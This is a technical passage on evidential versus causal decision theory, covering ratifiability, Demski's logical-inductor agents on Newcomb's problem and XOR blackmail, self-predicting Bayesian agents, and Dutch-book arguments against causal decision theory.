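An evidential fan buys a mug, probably the right one. A causal fan treats the favourite team as a fixed fact that the purchase cannot influence, gives each team a probability of 1/5, and buys no mug. Demski adds a tiny bonus for the favourite team to preserve the correlation among fans who calculate like this. The bonus breaks the tie between mugs for the evidential fan but is far too small to make the causal fan buy one.

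Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, used a similar structure to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. They believe the screen flashes a subliminal message exactly when there is popcorn, and that they will go for some only if the message influences them. Going would then be a near-certain sign of popcorn, so an evidential agent goes. As it becomes more confident that it will go, it also becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Even if deliberation eventually removes the correlation, the agent is by then convinced that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks the person should clearly stay seated, and concludes that screening off is not enough to make evidential and causal decision theory agree.

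Sobel's case is less convincing than the mug case because the correlation disappears when the agent decides by calculating expected utility. If the agent goes because of that calculation, it would have gone whatever the screen had flashed, so its going isn't evidence of popcorn. An agent that knew this about itself would stay seated. The fan's tie-breaking bonus still influences the choice when the fan calculates, so the purchase is good evidence about the team.

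Incomplete self-knowledge can therefore lead an evidential agent to give up a harmless pleasure because taking it would be evidence of something bad, and it can lead a causal agent to miss a benefit that its own choice would have shown to be available. Neither loss occurs if the agent can learn the missing fact before it chooses. A robot that knows it is a smoke-lover expects the hunter whether or not it smokes. Smoking then gives it −90 instead of −100 in Demski's problem and 10 instead of 0 in Treutlein's, so it smokes in both under either theory. Similarly, a fan who remembers the team buys the right mug.

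## What do agents with learned logical beliefs choose?

An agent built on a logical inductor assigns prices to its own possible outputs and keeps correcting them from experience, so it knows much more about itself than the robots or the football fan do. If conditioning on "A() = a" is plain evidential decision theory, this agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay in XOR blackmail, while a causal agent with the same beliefs should take both boxes and refuse to pay. If the convergence claim holds, the two should choose alike. In 2017, Abram Demski proved results about one evidential design and one causal design. The two mostly do choose alike, but unexpectedly, the evidential design can end up taking both boxes and the causal design can end up paying the blackmailer.

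### Choices that still look best once made

These results depend on ratifiability, a condition that Richard Jeffrey introduced to bring evidential agents closer to causal ones. Write E_c for the agent's expectations once it has updated on choosing c. Then c is ratifiable if

E_c[U | do(A=c)] ≥ E_c[U | do(A=a)] for every available action a.

The agent learns from its choice, then compares the alternatives while holding everything it has learned fixed. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that updates on taking one box becomes 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Taking both would still add $1,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that updates on taking both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty and still prefers to have the $1,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. Brian Skyrms argued that, on perhaps the only reasonable reading of Jeffrey's condition, an evidential agent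 that obeys it picks what a causal agent would pick after learning which action it was going to take.

Demski arrived at the same condition while looking for a rule to handle both the lesion and the forgetful football fan. A fan who updates on buying a particular mug is 95% sure it is the right one and doesn't want to swap it, so each mug is a ratifiable choice. But buying nothing is ratifiable too, because a fan who updates on buying nothing learns nothing about the team and still gives each mug a one-in-five chance of being right. Treutlein's robots have the same problem. A smoke-lover that updates on smoking expects the hunter and is glad to smoke, while one that updates on abstaining remains unsure of its type and thinks smoking is too risky.

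The condition also corrects the cosmic-ray agent, which avoided the better of two actions because taking it would indicate damaged circuits. If the agent updates on taking the worse action, it concludes that its circuits are sound. The better action is then worth 10 and the worse one 5, so the worse action is not ratifiable. If the agent instead updates on taking the better action, it concludes that its circuits are damaged. That action is ratifiable because a damaged agent gets −90 from it and −95 from the worse one.

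When several choices are ratifiable, picking the one with the highest expected utility can reintroduce the evidential error. Suppose that Treutlein's smoke-lovers also assign a value of −1,000 to being smoke-lovers. A robot that abstains gives itself an even chance of being one, so its expected utility is −500. A robot that smokes knows that it is one and expects −990. The rule therefore favours abstaining, even though abstaining doesn't change whether a robot is a smoke-lover. Demski concluded that selecting among ratifiable choices is as hard as the original problem of selecting an action.

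Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who wants them to differ, and whose opponent is good at predicting, will regret either choice on learning that it has made it. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, allows mixed choices in such cases. He holds that the theory governs what the agent believes about its own action, and that the agent may then do anything compatible with that belief. A player who gives heads and tails equal probability has no reason to change either the belief or the act. The fixed-point theorem that Taylor used for her oracles guarantees that such a state exists.

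### What an action reveals to an agent that knows its policy

Joyce's version requires an agent to know the probabilities of its actions. Demski applied the same requirement to an evidential agent that explores. Such an agent knows its policy, meaning what it will do apart from the outcome of its own random bits. Let z be any fact that may depend on the policy but not on those bits. Then

P(z | A=a, policy) = P(z | policy)

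and the action carries no news about z. The evidential and causal expectations differ only through such news, so here they coincide.

Two copies of one program, using different random bits, play a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector. Suppose both cooperate 99% of the time and know it. Whatever one copy does this time, the other cooperates with probability 0.99. The conditional expectation is 0.99 · 2 = 1.98 for cooperating and 0.99 · 3 + 0.01 · 1 = 2.98 for defecting. The evidential agent defects, so the two copies cannot keep up their cooperative policy.

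This goes further than the tickle defence, under which the agent's output was still informative about a predictor who had run the program. An agent that knows its policy already knows most of what it could learn about the predictor from its output. It has yet to learn only the outcomes of whatever it leaves to chance, and an outsider might know even those.

In Death in Damascus, suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. A causal agent flees with probability q and thinks Death has predicted this probability but not the outcome. Staying is then worth q · $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth (1 − q) · $1,000,000 − $1,000, which are equal at q = 0.4995. If Death foresees every random bit, the agent dies in either city, and fleeing costs it $499.50 on average. An evidential agent that knows how well Death predicts stays and saves the money, so ratifiability has not made the two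 theories agree. Khan attributes the difficulty to the problem's instability, since as soon as the agent leans towards one city, the other looks better.

Demski proposed closing this gap from the causal side with a rule he called the law of logical causality. If conditioning on some event changes the probability that an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat that event as causally downstream of the action. The rule covers Death's forecast, because someone who learned it would know where the agent was going. The agent must therefore reason as if its choice of city determined where Death goes, so it stays put. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor's forecast also counts as downstream, so a causal agent that obeys the law takes one box.

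A reader asked whether the law just says that an agent knows what it will do. Demski replied that the agent may not know. Two equally clever friends playing rock-paper-scissors each have a reason to switch once they notice they favour one move, so neither can foresee their own move. Each can still know that they are evenly balanced between the moves and give accurate probabilities. An agent's knowledge of the state of its own deliberation does the screening off.

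The law has an awkward consequence when a hidden cause acts after the decision. Suppose a lesion makes the hand reach for a cigarette regardless of what the agent has decided. Even an agent that knows its policy perfectly would revise its probability of smoking if it learned that it had the lesion. Under the law, the lesion then counts as downstream of smoking, and Demski suggested that this might be correct. But an agent that accepted this would give up smoking to avoid a lesion it already had or lacked. He offered the law as a rough constraint and thought that the argument badly needed formalizing.

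### Two designs

Demski's two agents differ in a single condition. Before its nth decision, each runs a logical inductor for n steps, which supplies prices P_n and expectations E_n. Write A_n for the agent's action and U_n for its utility. Both agents explore pseudorandomly, as described earlier, whenever the sentence X_n is true. On all other rounds, they choose as follows:

LIEDT takes the action with the highest E_n[U_n | A_n=a].

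LICDT takes the action with the highest E_n[U_n | A_n=a and X_n].

LIEDT is the simplest learning version of the proposal to use conditional expectation as counterfactual reasoning. LICDT instead judges each action by what happens when the agent takes it at random, as an experiment. In a clinical trial, doctors assign a drug at random so that the patients who receive it do not differ in advance from those who don't, and any later difference must come from the drug. Similarly, an action taken at random should give the agent evidence about the action's effects but not about its hidden causes. Both agents add their observations to the inductor's database of established facts, so they choose based on their current evidence and are not updateless.

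### Newcomb's problem with an equally good predictor

For the evidential design, Demski set up a predictor who uses the same logical inductor as the agent. She puts money in the opaque box in proportion to the price of "the agent takes one box". Taking one box means giving up the 1 in the transparent box. Leaving out a constant, the utility is

U_n = 10 · P_n(A_n=one) − I(A_n=one)

where I(A_n=one) is 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 otherwise.

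Demski's theorem is that LIEDT converges to taking both boxes whenever it is not exploring. For the proof, let p be the price P_n(A_n=one). The agent knows this number, by the self-knowledge result in *Logical Induction*. Exploration keeps the probability of each action above zero, so the agent can condition on either one, and p is the same number in both cases. The agent's estimates therefore approach

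E_n[U_n | A_n=one] = 10p − 1

E_n[U_n | A_n=both] = 10p

Once the errors in these estimates are small compared with the difference of 1, taking both boxes always looks better.

In the usual version of the problem, conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99. Here it doesn't change that probability, because the agent already knows exactly what the predictor thinks. LICDT reaches the same two numbers and also takes both boxes.

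Both agents lose a lot of utility this way. If the prices are accurate, an agent's average utility is 10p − p = 9p, whatever it does. With an exploration rate of 1%, an agent that takes one box only when exploring, and then about half the time, has p = 0.005 and averages 0.045. One that takes both boxes only that rarely has p = 0.995 and averages 8.955. Demski later pointed out that comparing an agent's performance with that of an agent that picks the best action in the true environment is therefore a poor test. In this problem, the agent used for comparison also takes both boxes.

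The result reverses if the predictor simply knows what the agent will do. The utility is then

U_n = 10 · I(A_n=one) − I(A_n=one) = 9 · I(A_n=one)

and both designs take one box. LICDT does so because the box is full every time it takes one box as an experiment, and empty every time it experiments with taking both.

Suppose the two predictors are combined into one who knows the action outright with probability s and otherwise relies on the price p. The conditional expectation is then 10(s + (1 − s)p) − 1 for one-boxing and 10(1 − s)p for two-boxing. The difference is 10s − 1, so both agents switch to one-boxing when s passes 0.1. For them to switch, the predictor must know something about the action that the agent does not, and high overall accuracy is not enough. If p = 0.005, for example, a predictor who has only the price is almost always right, but the agent learns nothing from her forecast.

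### Blackmail by a perfect predictor

The blackmail theorem uses the same perfect researcher and simpler figures as before. A disaster that costs 2 occurs in 1% of rounds, now pseudorandomly, and the researcher asks for 1. Demski proved that LICDT converges to paying when it receives a letter, except when it is exploring.

The proof follows what the agent sees in its experiments. Once it holds a letter, paying as an experiment always goes with no disaster, and refusing always goes with one. The inductor learns both patterns, so that

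E_n[U_n | letter, pay, X_n] = −1

E_n[U_n | letter, refuse, X_n] = −2

and the agent pays. These are the same expectations that make an evidential agent pay. The experiments were supposed to remove them, but a researcher who can foresee the pseudorandom choice can make her letter depend on it. Random assignment reveals effects only if nobody knows the assignments in advance and acts on them.

The agents refuse if the researcher knows no more about their actions than they do. Suppose she uses her own random bits to forecast payment with probability p, the inductor's price. The letter is then evidence about the disaster and her forecast, but the agent's actual choice provides no further evidence about either. The probability of a disaster is therefore the same whether the agent pays or refuses, and refusing saves 1.

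Demski later noticed that LICDT and LIEDT can also refuse a perfect predictor, for a reason he thought terrible. It happens when disasters are much rarer than exploration and the agents explore by a probabilistic chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure of an action does something else. Let δ be the probability of a disaster and f the share of rounds in which the agent would pay if it got a letter. By Bayes' theorem,

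P(pay | letter) = f(1 − δ) / (f(1 − δ) + (1 − f)δ)

Suppose δ = 1/100,000 and the rule applies when the agent is more than 99% sure of an action. If the agent would pay in even 1% of rounds, nearly all letters arrive because it is about to pay, and the formula gives 0.999. The agent learns this, becomes too sure that it will pay, and refuses. So f has to fall to about one round in a thousand, where the formula gives 0.99. In the other rounds, the researcher finds that the agent would refuse, and she normally sends nothing.

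The agent's average loss is about 0.001, compared with about 1 for an agent that always pays. Yet when it refuses, it is 99% confident that it will pay. That belief is statistically accurate, since it pays in response to 99% of the letters it actually receives. Its low average loss depends on disasters being rare. When disasters occur in 1% of rounds, as in the theorem, and its confidence is capped at 99.99%, the same formula makes it ready to pay in 99% of rounds. Demski added that other ways of exploring do only slightly better against perfect predictors.

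### When the two designs must agree

LIEDT and LICDT agree in all these cases, which is to be expected if LIEDT settles on one action. It then takes every other action only when exploring, so its conditional expectations for those actions are the ones LICDT uses. The two can differ only over the favoured action, and only if that action reliably turns out differently when the agent takes it on purpose than when it explores. This happens to the security-guard applicant, whose employer reacts to a policy of theft but might overlook a random theft. Demski excluded these problems because an environment that responds to an agent's reasons can be designed to punish any decision theory.

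He called a decision problem fair if the limiting expected utility of each action depends only on the limits of the agent's action probabilities and is the same whether the agent explores or chooses deliberately. A fair problem is continuous if small changes in the limiting probabilities make only small changes in the utilities. Every continuous fair problem has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that are a best response to the utilities they produce. If either agent converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and the equilibria are the same for both.

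They need not converge to the same one, however. Suppose going left yields p and going right yields 1 − p, where p is the inductor's price for going left. An agent then does best by repeating whichever action it has mostly taken, so arbitrary differences in early prices can lead LIEDT to settle on one action and LICDT on the other. Either agent might also fail to converge.

Demski could prove agreement only for a much simpler class of problems, in which utility depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same utility. Exploration guarantees that the inductor keeps getting data on every action, so its estimates become accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, and both agents converge to taking the best one. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor belongs to this class, since its utility reduces to 9 · I(A_n=one).

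Deterministically fair problems are a wider class, in which the payoff in round n depends only on the action and on the prices the agent's own inductor gives its actions in that round. Newcomb's problem with an equally good predictor and the left-right problem are both examples. Demski conjectured that in continuous problems of this kind, if LICDT can converge to some mixture of actions using one logical inductor, then LIEDT can converge to the same mixture using some logical inductor, and vice versa. He did not prove it. He was also unhappy with building the agent's inductor into the definition, because different inductors then give different problems.

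### Are these agents really evidential and causal?

LIEDT still follows evidential decision theory when it takes both boxes, because it maximizes conditional expected utility. Its choice depends on the beliefs it starts from, which the theory does not specify. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about their own evidential agent, which takes one box if it is certain that it is disposed to take one, and both if it is certain that it is disposed to take both. They count this against the theory, though LIEDT at least gets its beliefs about itself from its record.

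One could also object that Demski's first theorem is not about Newcomb's problem. According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), one condition for a genuine case is that nothing the chooser knows should alter the predictor's chance of being right given either choice. LIEDT's knowledge of p violates this condition. If p is 0.005, the predictor's chance of being right is 0.5% given one box and 99.5% given both. On this view, the agent in the theorem no longer faces Newcomb's problem because it has learned p.

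Demski replies to objections of this kind that people rarely apply the two theories to the same problem. A causal agent receives a diagram of physical influences, while an evidential agent receives a ready-made correlation between its act and the forecast. Suppose the evidential agent receives the same physical facts as the causal agent. The predictor based her forecast on past observations of the agent. The agent may know those observations as well as she does, but it doesn't know her conclusion, which is a logical fact. The claim that an evidential agent takes one box therefore assumes a particular way of handling logical uncertainty, and logical induction does not always handle it that way.

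LICDT fits its name less well. Its expectation matches E[U | do(A=a)] only if exploration is independent of everything the action does not influence, and a perfect predictor violates this condition. Causal decision theorists would say that the opaque box was full or empty before the experiment began, and that the agent has mistaken a correlation for an effect. Demski treats the same behaviour as an instance of the law of logical causality. An agent that learns about causes only by experiment cannot discover that a predictor which foresees its experiments is causally upstream of it.

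Neal also divides Newcomb's problem by the quality of the predictor, but keeps the ordinary notion of cause. He argues that one should take both boxes against feasible predictors, who use statistical patterns to guess what people will do. Near-perfect prediction would, he argues, require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the simulated person, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, the best course may be to choose at random. Like LICDT, Neal takes one box against near-perfect prediction and two otherwise, but his argument requires a simulation, while LICDT would also take one box if the predictor had found a short proof of what LICDT does.

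### Learners without a logical inductor

Ratifiability also limits much simpler agents. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. They prove that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. For example, suppose a predictor reads the policy of a learner that nearly always takes one box. When the learner occasionally takes both, it usually finds the opaque box full and also gets the extra money, so its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing and its behaviour changes. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some problems the learner normally cannot reach it and so never settles down.

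Choosing a whole policy removes the limit. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that considers a set of possible environments and looks for a policy with the best guaranteed result. In its Newcomb experiment, the boxes hold 1 and either 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The average reward is

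10 · (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − p)

which rises with p when α is above 0.55. The agent, which knew the reward structure, found the best policy at every accuracy tested. With α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. An agent that knew p and compared single actions would choose both boxes at any α, because the forecast depends on its policy and not on how its random bits turn out.

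### Bayesian agents that predict themselves

Recent theorems about Bayesian agents show that whether self-knowledge turns an evidential agent into a causal one depends on what the agent believed about itself at the start, even when the predictor knows no more than the agent.

Some results support the convergence claim. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI whose prior treats the agent and its environment as independent programs. When this agent conditions on its own actions, it makes essentially the same predictions as ordinary AIXI, which does not count its actions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent choosing by conditional expectation behaves exactly like a standard Bayesian agent if its prior makes its policy independent of its environment. When such agents play a repeated game and can see each other's moves, they approach a Nash equilibrium,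 in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Players who believe that the others choose their strategies independently also approach a Nash equilibrium. The same construction yields an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

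Without independence, an action can be evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter's self-predicting variant gives more weight to hypotheses that correctly predicted the agent's own actions, then uses those hypotheses to predict the agent's observations. They also describe an intermediate version that allows evidential hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predict observations. They say this version seems to give some weight to both theories while judging them "by the standards of CDT".

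Meulemans and colleagues show that such correlations can survive accurate self-prediction. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with probability c that the other is an exact copy of itself and 1 − c that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced the moves so far. With the payoffs above, an agent gains 1 by cooperating if the other is a copy and loses 1 if it is not. It therefore cooperates once a copy is more likely than not, which happens when

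c / (1 − c) > m

Suppose c is 0.1 and, in the early rounds, each joint defection halves m. After four rounds m is 1/16, which is below 1/9, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If c is too small, they defect forever. Either way, each agent's predictions of its own moves and the other's become accurate.

LIEDT would not sustain this cooperation if the copies explored with different random bits, because each would occasionally defect alone and get a payoff of 3. Meulemans and colleagues' agents never explore this way. Their prior gives every sequence of moves a positive probability, so the expectation conditional on defecting is always defined, but once they cooperate they stop testing it. Beliefs about an action the agent never takes can go uncorrected, as with the rich trader in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

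Against a real copy, the agent is right to believe that if it defected, the other player would too. But suppose the other player follows a fixed script, defecting for four rounds and cooperating from then on. The agent sees the same moves, holds the same belief and cooperates, earning 2 a round when it could earn 3 by defecting.

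## Must a rational agent's counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones?

Demski's agents usually end up with counterfactual and conditional expectations that agree, but his theorems about them do not show that a rational agent has to be like this. He argued for that separately, in a series of essays. Write C(a) for an agent's counterfactual expectation for action a. His claim is that

C(a) = E[U | A=a]

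for every action a that the agent might take. The claim isn't limited to physical causes, since C may allow an agent's output to influence what its copies do. It is also weaker than a case for EDT, because it only tells us which numbers a good theory of counterfactuals has to produce.

### A decision with no hidden causes

One argument uses Bayes nets, which are graphs like Pearl's with a table of probabilities for each variable. Demski's net has a variable D for the agent's mixed strategy, which lists the probability of each action, and a variable A for the action it ends up taking. He needs four premises:

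- The causal and evidential agents have the same net. The causal agent reads its arrows as causes, and the evidential agent uses only the probabilities.
- Every strategy open to the agent gives every action a positive probability.
- The agent knows D.
- Nothing except D directly causes A.

The counterfactual and conditional expectations can differ only if the action gives evidence about things it does not influence. In this net, the action could give such evidence only through D, which the agent already knows, so the expectations are equal. For the same reason, an agent that knows its own policy defects against a copy of itself with different random bits.

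Demski considers the fourth premise the shakiest. Suppose an agent decides to smoke with probability 0.1, but half of such agents have a lesion that interferes with the hand and raises the probability to 0.3. The agent knows its decision perfectly. Even so,

P(lesion | smoke) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

P(lesion | abstain) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44

If smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and the lesion subtracts 100, the conditional expectations are −65 for smoking and about −44 for abstaining. Holding the probability of the lesion at 1/2 gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so the theories disagree about whether to smoke.

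Demski tends to think that nets like this get the causal structure wrong, and that anything besides the decision that seems to cause the action should be drawn as an effect of the action. The lesion would then be an effect of smoking. An agent that learned about causes by trying different actions would find lesions more often when it smoked, and would conclude that smoking causes them. A reader objected that two distant copies of a deterministic program with the same information would act in perfect correlation, but their actions can't each be an effect of the other. Demski answered that each copy should think of itself as controlling the other through logic. Each copy would then draw an arrow from its own action to the other's, so the two copies would need different graphs.

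The first premise leaves out agents whose causal beliefs conflict with their probabilities, which can easily happen when an agent has limited time to think. Demski excludes them because he doesn't think it makes sense to judge a theory on an inconsistent description of a problem. But a defender of either theory could say that the theories differ in exactly these cases.

One can relax the second premise by defining conditional expectations as limits, as Taylor did. The equality then extends to actions with probability zero if the counterfactual expectations are limits of the same kind, though Demski had no argument that they must be.

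### Expectations that experience keeps contradicting

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski starts from the principle that supposing a true statement should lead only to true conclusions. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should give us ordinary arithmetic. An agent that fully understands its situation should therefore have an accurate counterfactual for the action it actually takes.

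An agent that is still learning can't be held to this equality from the start. Demski asks only that there be no systematic way to correct its counterfactuals, much as no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor without limit. If the agent keeps taking an action in similar situations, its predictions for that action should not be consistently too high or consistently too low.

He applies this to an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent gets 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match, but the opponent sees the agent's coin before placing hers, so the agent always gets 0. After each round, the agent works out what the other side of its coin would have earned against the coin she played, which is always 1. It learns that the better action is whichever one it does not take. It therefore picks the side it least expects itself to pick, which makes its choices look random, and its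 counterfactual expectation for each side converges to 1/2. Its conditional expectation for each side is 0, which the agent also knows but doesn't use to choose.

If the agent can also decline to play and receive a certain 1/4, the causal agent still plays, because it expects 1/2 from playing, and it gets 0 again. (Demski writes that the evidential agent plays here, evidently by mistake, since that agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4.) The causal agent's estimate also fails the test that Oesterheld and colleagues set for agents that can't carry out every relevant computation, because it exceeds the average reward the agent receives.

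Sam Eisenstat, whose theorem on self-trust excludes such cases, tends to call the environment unfair because no choice of coin could do well in it. Demski blames the counterfactuals instead, arguing that if the opponent can see the coin, the agent would get 0 whichever side it played. The option of not playing supports Demski's reading. No agent can win the game, but any agent can decline to play, and the causal agent fails to decline only because of its counterfactuals.

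This argument applies only to actions that an agent keeps taking, which Demski calls a major caveat. In the simplified XOR blackmail, where the researcher asks for 1 and the disaster costs 2, a causal agent that always refuses can correctly expect −2 on receiving a letter. It can also believe that paying would have left it with −3, because it holds the disaster fixed. An evidential agent that always pays correctly expects −1 and believes that refusing would have brought −2. Neither agent ever observes anything that contradicts its beliefs, and they go on acting differently. Demski's intuition was that the blackmail calls for updateless choice and so shouldn't count against him.

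### Beliefs after the act

Philosophers already had a related result. As Fusco explains in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proved it in the paper where they stated CDT in terms of counterfactual sentences. Write a → s for "if the agent were to do a, s would result". They assume that whenever a is true, a → s is true exactly when s is. Then

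P(a → s | a) = P((a → s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

so an agent that learns it has done a will believe the counterfactual exactly as strongly as its old conditional probability for s. For example, someone almost sure of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem may think it very unlikely that the opaque box would be full if they took it alone. If they then find that they have taken it alone, they give the same counterfactual a probability of 0.99.

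The lemma raises a problem for the philosopher Andy Egan's proposal that agents should choose by the causal beliefs they will have after acting. In his example, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. A brain lesion causes both murderous impulses and bad aim. Mary is fairly confident of her aim now, but if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would expect to miss. Egan concludes that she should not shoot. He also accepts that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But by the lemma, choosing by one's later causal beliefs is the same as choosing by conditional probability, which favours taking one box.

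Lewis rejected Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT because it implies that, for a fair coin nobody has tossed, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true. He preferred counterfactuals about chances, such as "the chance of heads would have been one half". Fusco proves that the collapse also happens with these counterfactuals. A causal decision theorist can take this to show that Egan's argument was an appeal to good news all along. Fusco prefers to deny that agents should update their beliefs in such counterfactuals by conditioning. Someone who learns that it might rain, for instance, must give rain a positive probability, but no ordinary update on a fact about the world has just that effect.

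The lemma settles what an agent should believe before it acts only if we add Egan's claim that the agent should already be using its later beliefs. The philosopher Huw Price makes the connection closer by tying causal belief to a deliberating agent's evidence. On his view, to think that a causes s is, roughly, to think that choosing a makes s more likely from the chooser's own standpoint. If taking one box is still evidence of a full box after the agent has considered everything it knows about its motives, then the agent should believe that its choice affects the contents. The equality then follows from what a causal belief is. Anyone who thinks that causes exist independently of an agent's evidence will reject this account of causal belief.

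### Buying a bet and selling it back

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers often use Dutch books to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) uses Death in Damascus to construct one against CDT. A causal agent goes to each city with probability 1/2, and its causal expectations give it an even chance of escaping, although Death always finds it.

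A bookmaker offers the agent two deals. As part of the same act as choosing a city, the agent may pay 1 for a ticket that returns 3 if it survives. It evaluates the ticket causally, at 0.5 · 3 − 1 = 0.5, and buys. Before the agent learns anything new, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent has now acted, so it relies on its ordinary beliefs, sees no chance of surviving, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. The agent can foresee the second offer, but the bookmaker will make it whether or not the agent buys the ticket, so refusing the ticket doesn't look any better.

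Alex Appel, who works on logical induction, objected that the trick might work only in Death in Damascus. He used a version of the cosmic-ray problem in which going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent goes right only if a ray hits it, so its conditional expectation for going right is −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is about −10. To profit from the difference in the same way, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, for example by selling it a ticket for 1 that returns 12 if it goes right unharmed. But going right with the ticket is then the best choice, worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1. An agent that goes right on purpose has no reason to think that a ray has hit it, so the conditional expectation rises and the difference disappears.

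Demski replied that the bets should be too small to affect the choice, and that the first bet should be made before the choice. Suppose the probability of a ray is one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth for a ticket that returns 2 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. While choosing, it is offered a tenth of a millionth to promise to pay back the 2 if the ticket wins. If it goes left, it accepts and loses nine tenths of a millionth overall. But if it considers going right, it still puts the chance of a ray at one in a million, so the promise would cost it two millionths on average and it should refuse. A Dutch book requires the agent to sell under every action, so this isn't one.

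His revised argument, from 2020, removes this flaw by measuring the payout from the agent's own counterfactual expectation. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and an agent that gives itself a 1% chance of taking one box. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0198, so

C(one box) = 0.0198 · $1,000,000 = $19,800

E[U | one box] = $990,000

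Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a certificate for $200. If the agent takes one box, the certificate pays whatever it finds there minus $19,800, and the agent owes the difference if this is negative. If it takes both boxes, the certificate is void. The agent hasn't started choosing yet, so it bets by its ordinary probabilities and values the certificate at

0.01 · ($990,000 − $19,800) = $9,702

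and buys it. Then, as part of the choice itself, it may sell the certificate back for $100. If it considers taking one box, it expects the certificate to pay $19,800 − $19,800 = 0, so it would rather have the $100. If it considers taking both, the certificate is void and it would also rather have the $100. It sells in either case and is $100 poorer. An evidential agent would not sell while taking one box, since given that choice it values the certificate at $970,200.

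In general, the certificate is worth P(A=a) times the difference between C(a) and E[U | A=a], so the bookmaker can take less when the action is less likely. If the agent's chance of taking one box were one in a million, the certificate would be worth about 98 cents. Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power might reasonably tolerate larger and longer-lasting differences for less likely actions, since it can only aim to limit its losses.

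The argument fails when the action has probability zero, because the certificate is then worthless. If the missing conditional expectation is filled in, perhaps by Taylor's method, the bookmaker could pay the agent to accept a bet on an action it is sure not to take, then offer to cancel the bet for a fee. But the agent does something else, so the bet lapses and the bookmaker loses what it paid. Demski shows only that a CDT agent will pay the fee if it has to choose between taking that action and taking the same action while paying to cancel the bet.

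### Can the bookmaker stay outside the problem?

One reader of the 2020 argument asked where the agent's uncertainty about its action comes from. Suppose the agent always decides to take both boxes, but a random device overrides its decision 1% of the time. The agent then sells the certificate only when its decision goes through, which is when the certificate is void. When the device overrides the decision, the agent still holds the certificate and collects about $970,000 on average, so buying it for $200 was an excellent deal.

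Demski answers that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including one that explores. Even if the device saves this agent from a loss, CDT still recommends selling the certificate while taking one box. He points out that causal decision theorists rely on the same standard when they use the smoking lesion, a situation that an agent following either theory might never face.

He adds that an agent can be uncertain of its action even without a device. A logical inductor is uncertain of its own prices, so an agent that uses one doesn't always know which action it will rate highest. He thinks the counterfactual and conditional expectations will converge for any efficiently computable sequence of actions whose probabilities are bounded away from zero. Without exploration, though, such an agent can usually foresee its choice unless two options are nearly tied, so the bets mostly constrain its expectations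 in close decisions.

If the agent is certain of what it will do, the argument covers only that one action. A causal agent sure of taking both boxes can agree with an evidential agent about the value of taking both, and still disagree about the value of taking one. Demski notes that agreeing about even that one action is a concession, because it rules out the causal agent in Death in Damascus that expects an even chance of surviving in whichever city it chooses.

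Another objection is that the bets change the problem. A bet on one's own action is a reason to take or avoid that action, and a reader argued that the agent should value the certificate using the probability that it will take one box if it buys the certificate. Demski assumes that buying has no influence on the later choice. The certificate's design supports this assumption, since by the agent's counterfactual expectations the certificate is worth nothing when the choice comes, and the resale price adds the same amount to every option. He can also divide all the payments by a thousand. But he must also assume that the agent's rule for counterfactuals doesn't, for example, predict a disaster if the agent accepts a bet. Ordinary Dutch book arguments rely on similar assumptions, and he grants that beliefs about things we can influence should perhaps follow different laws of probability.

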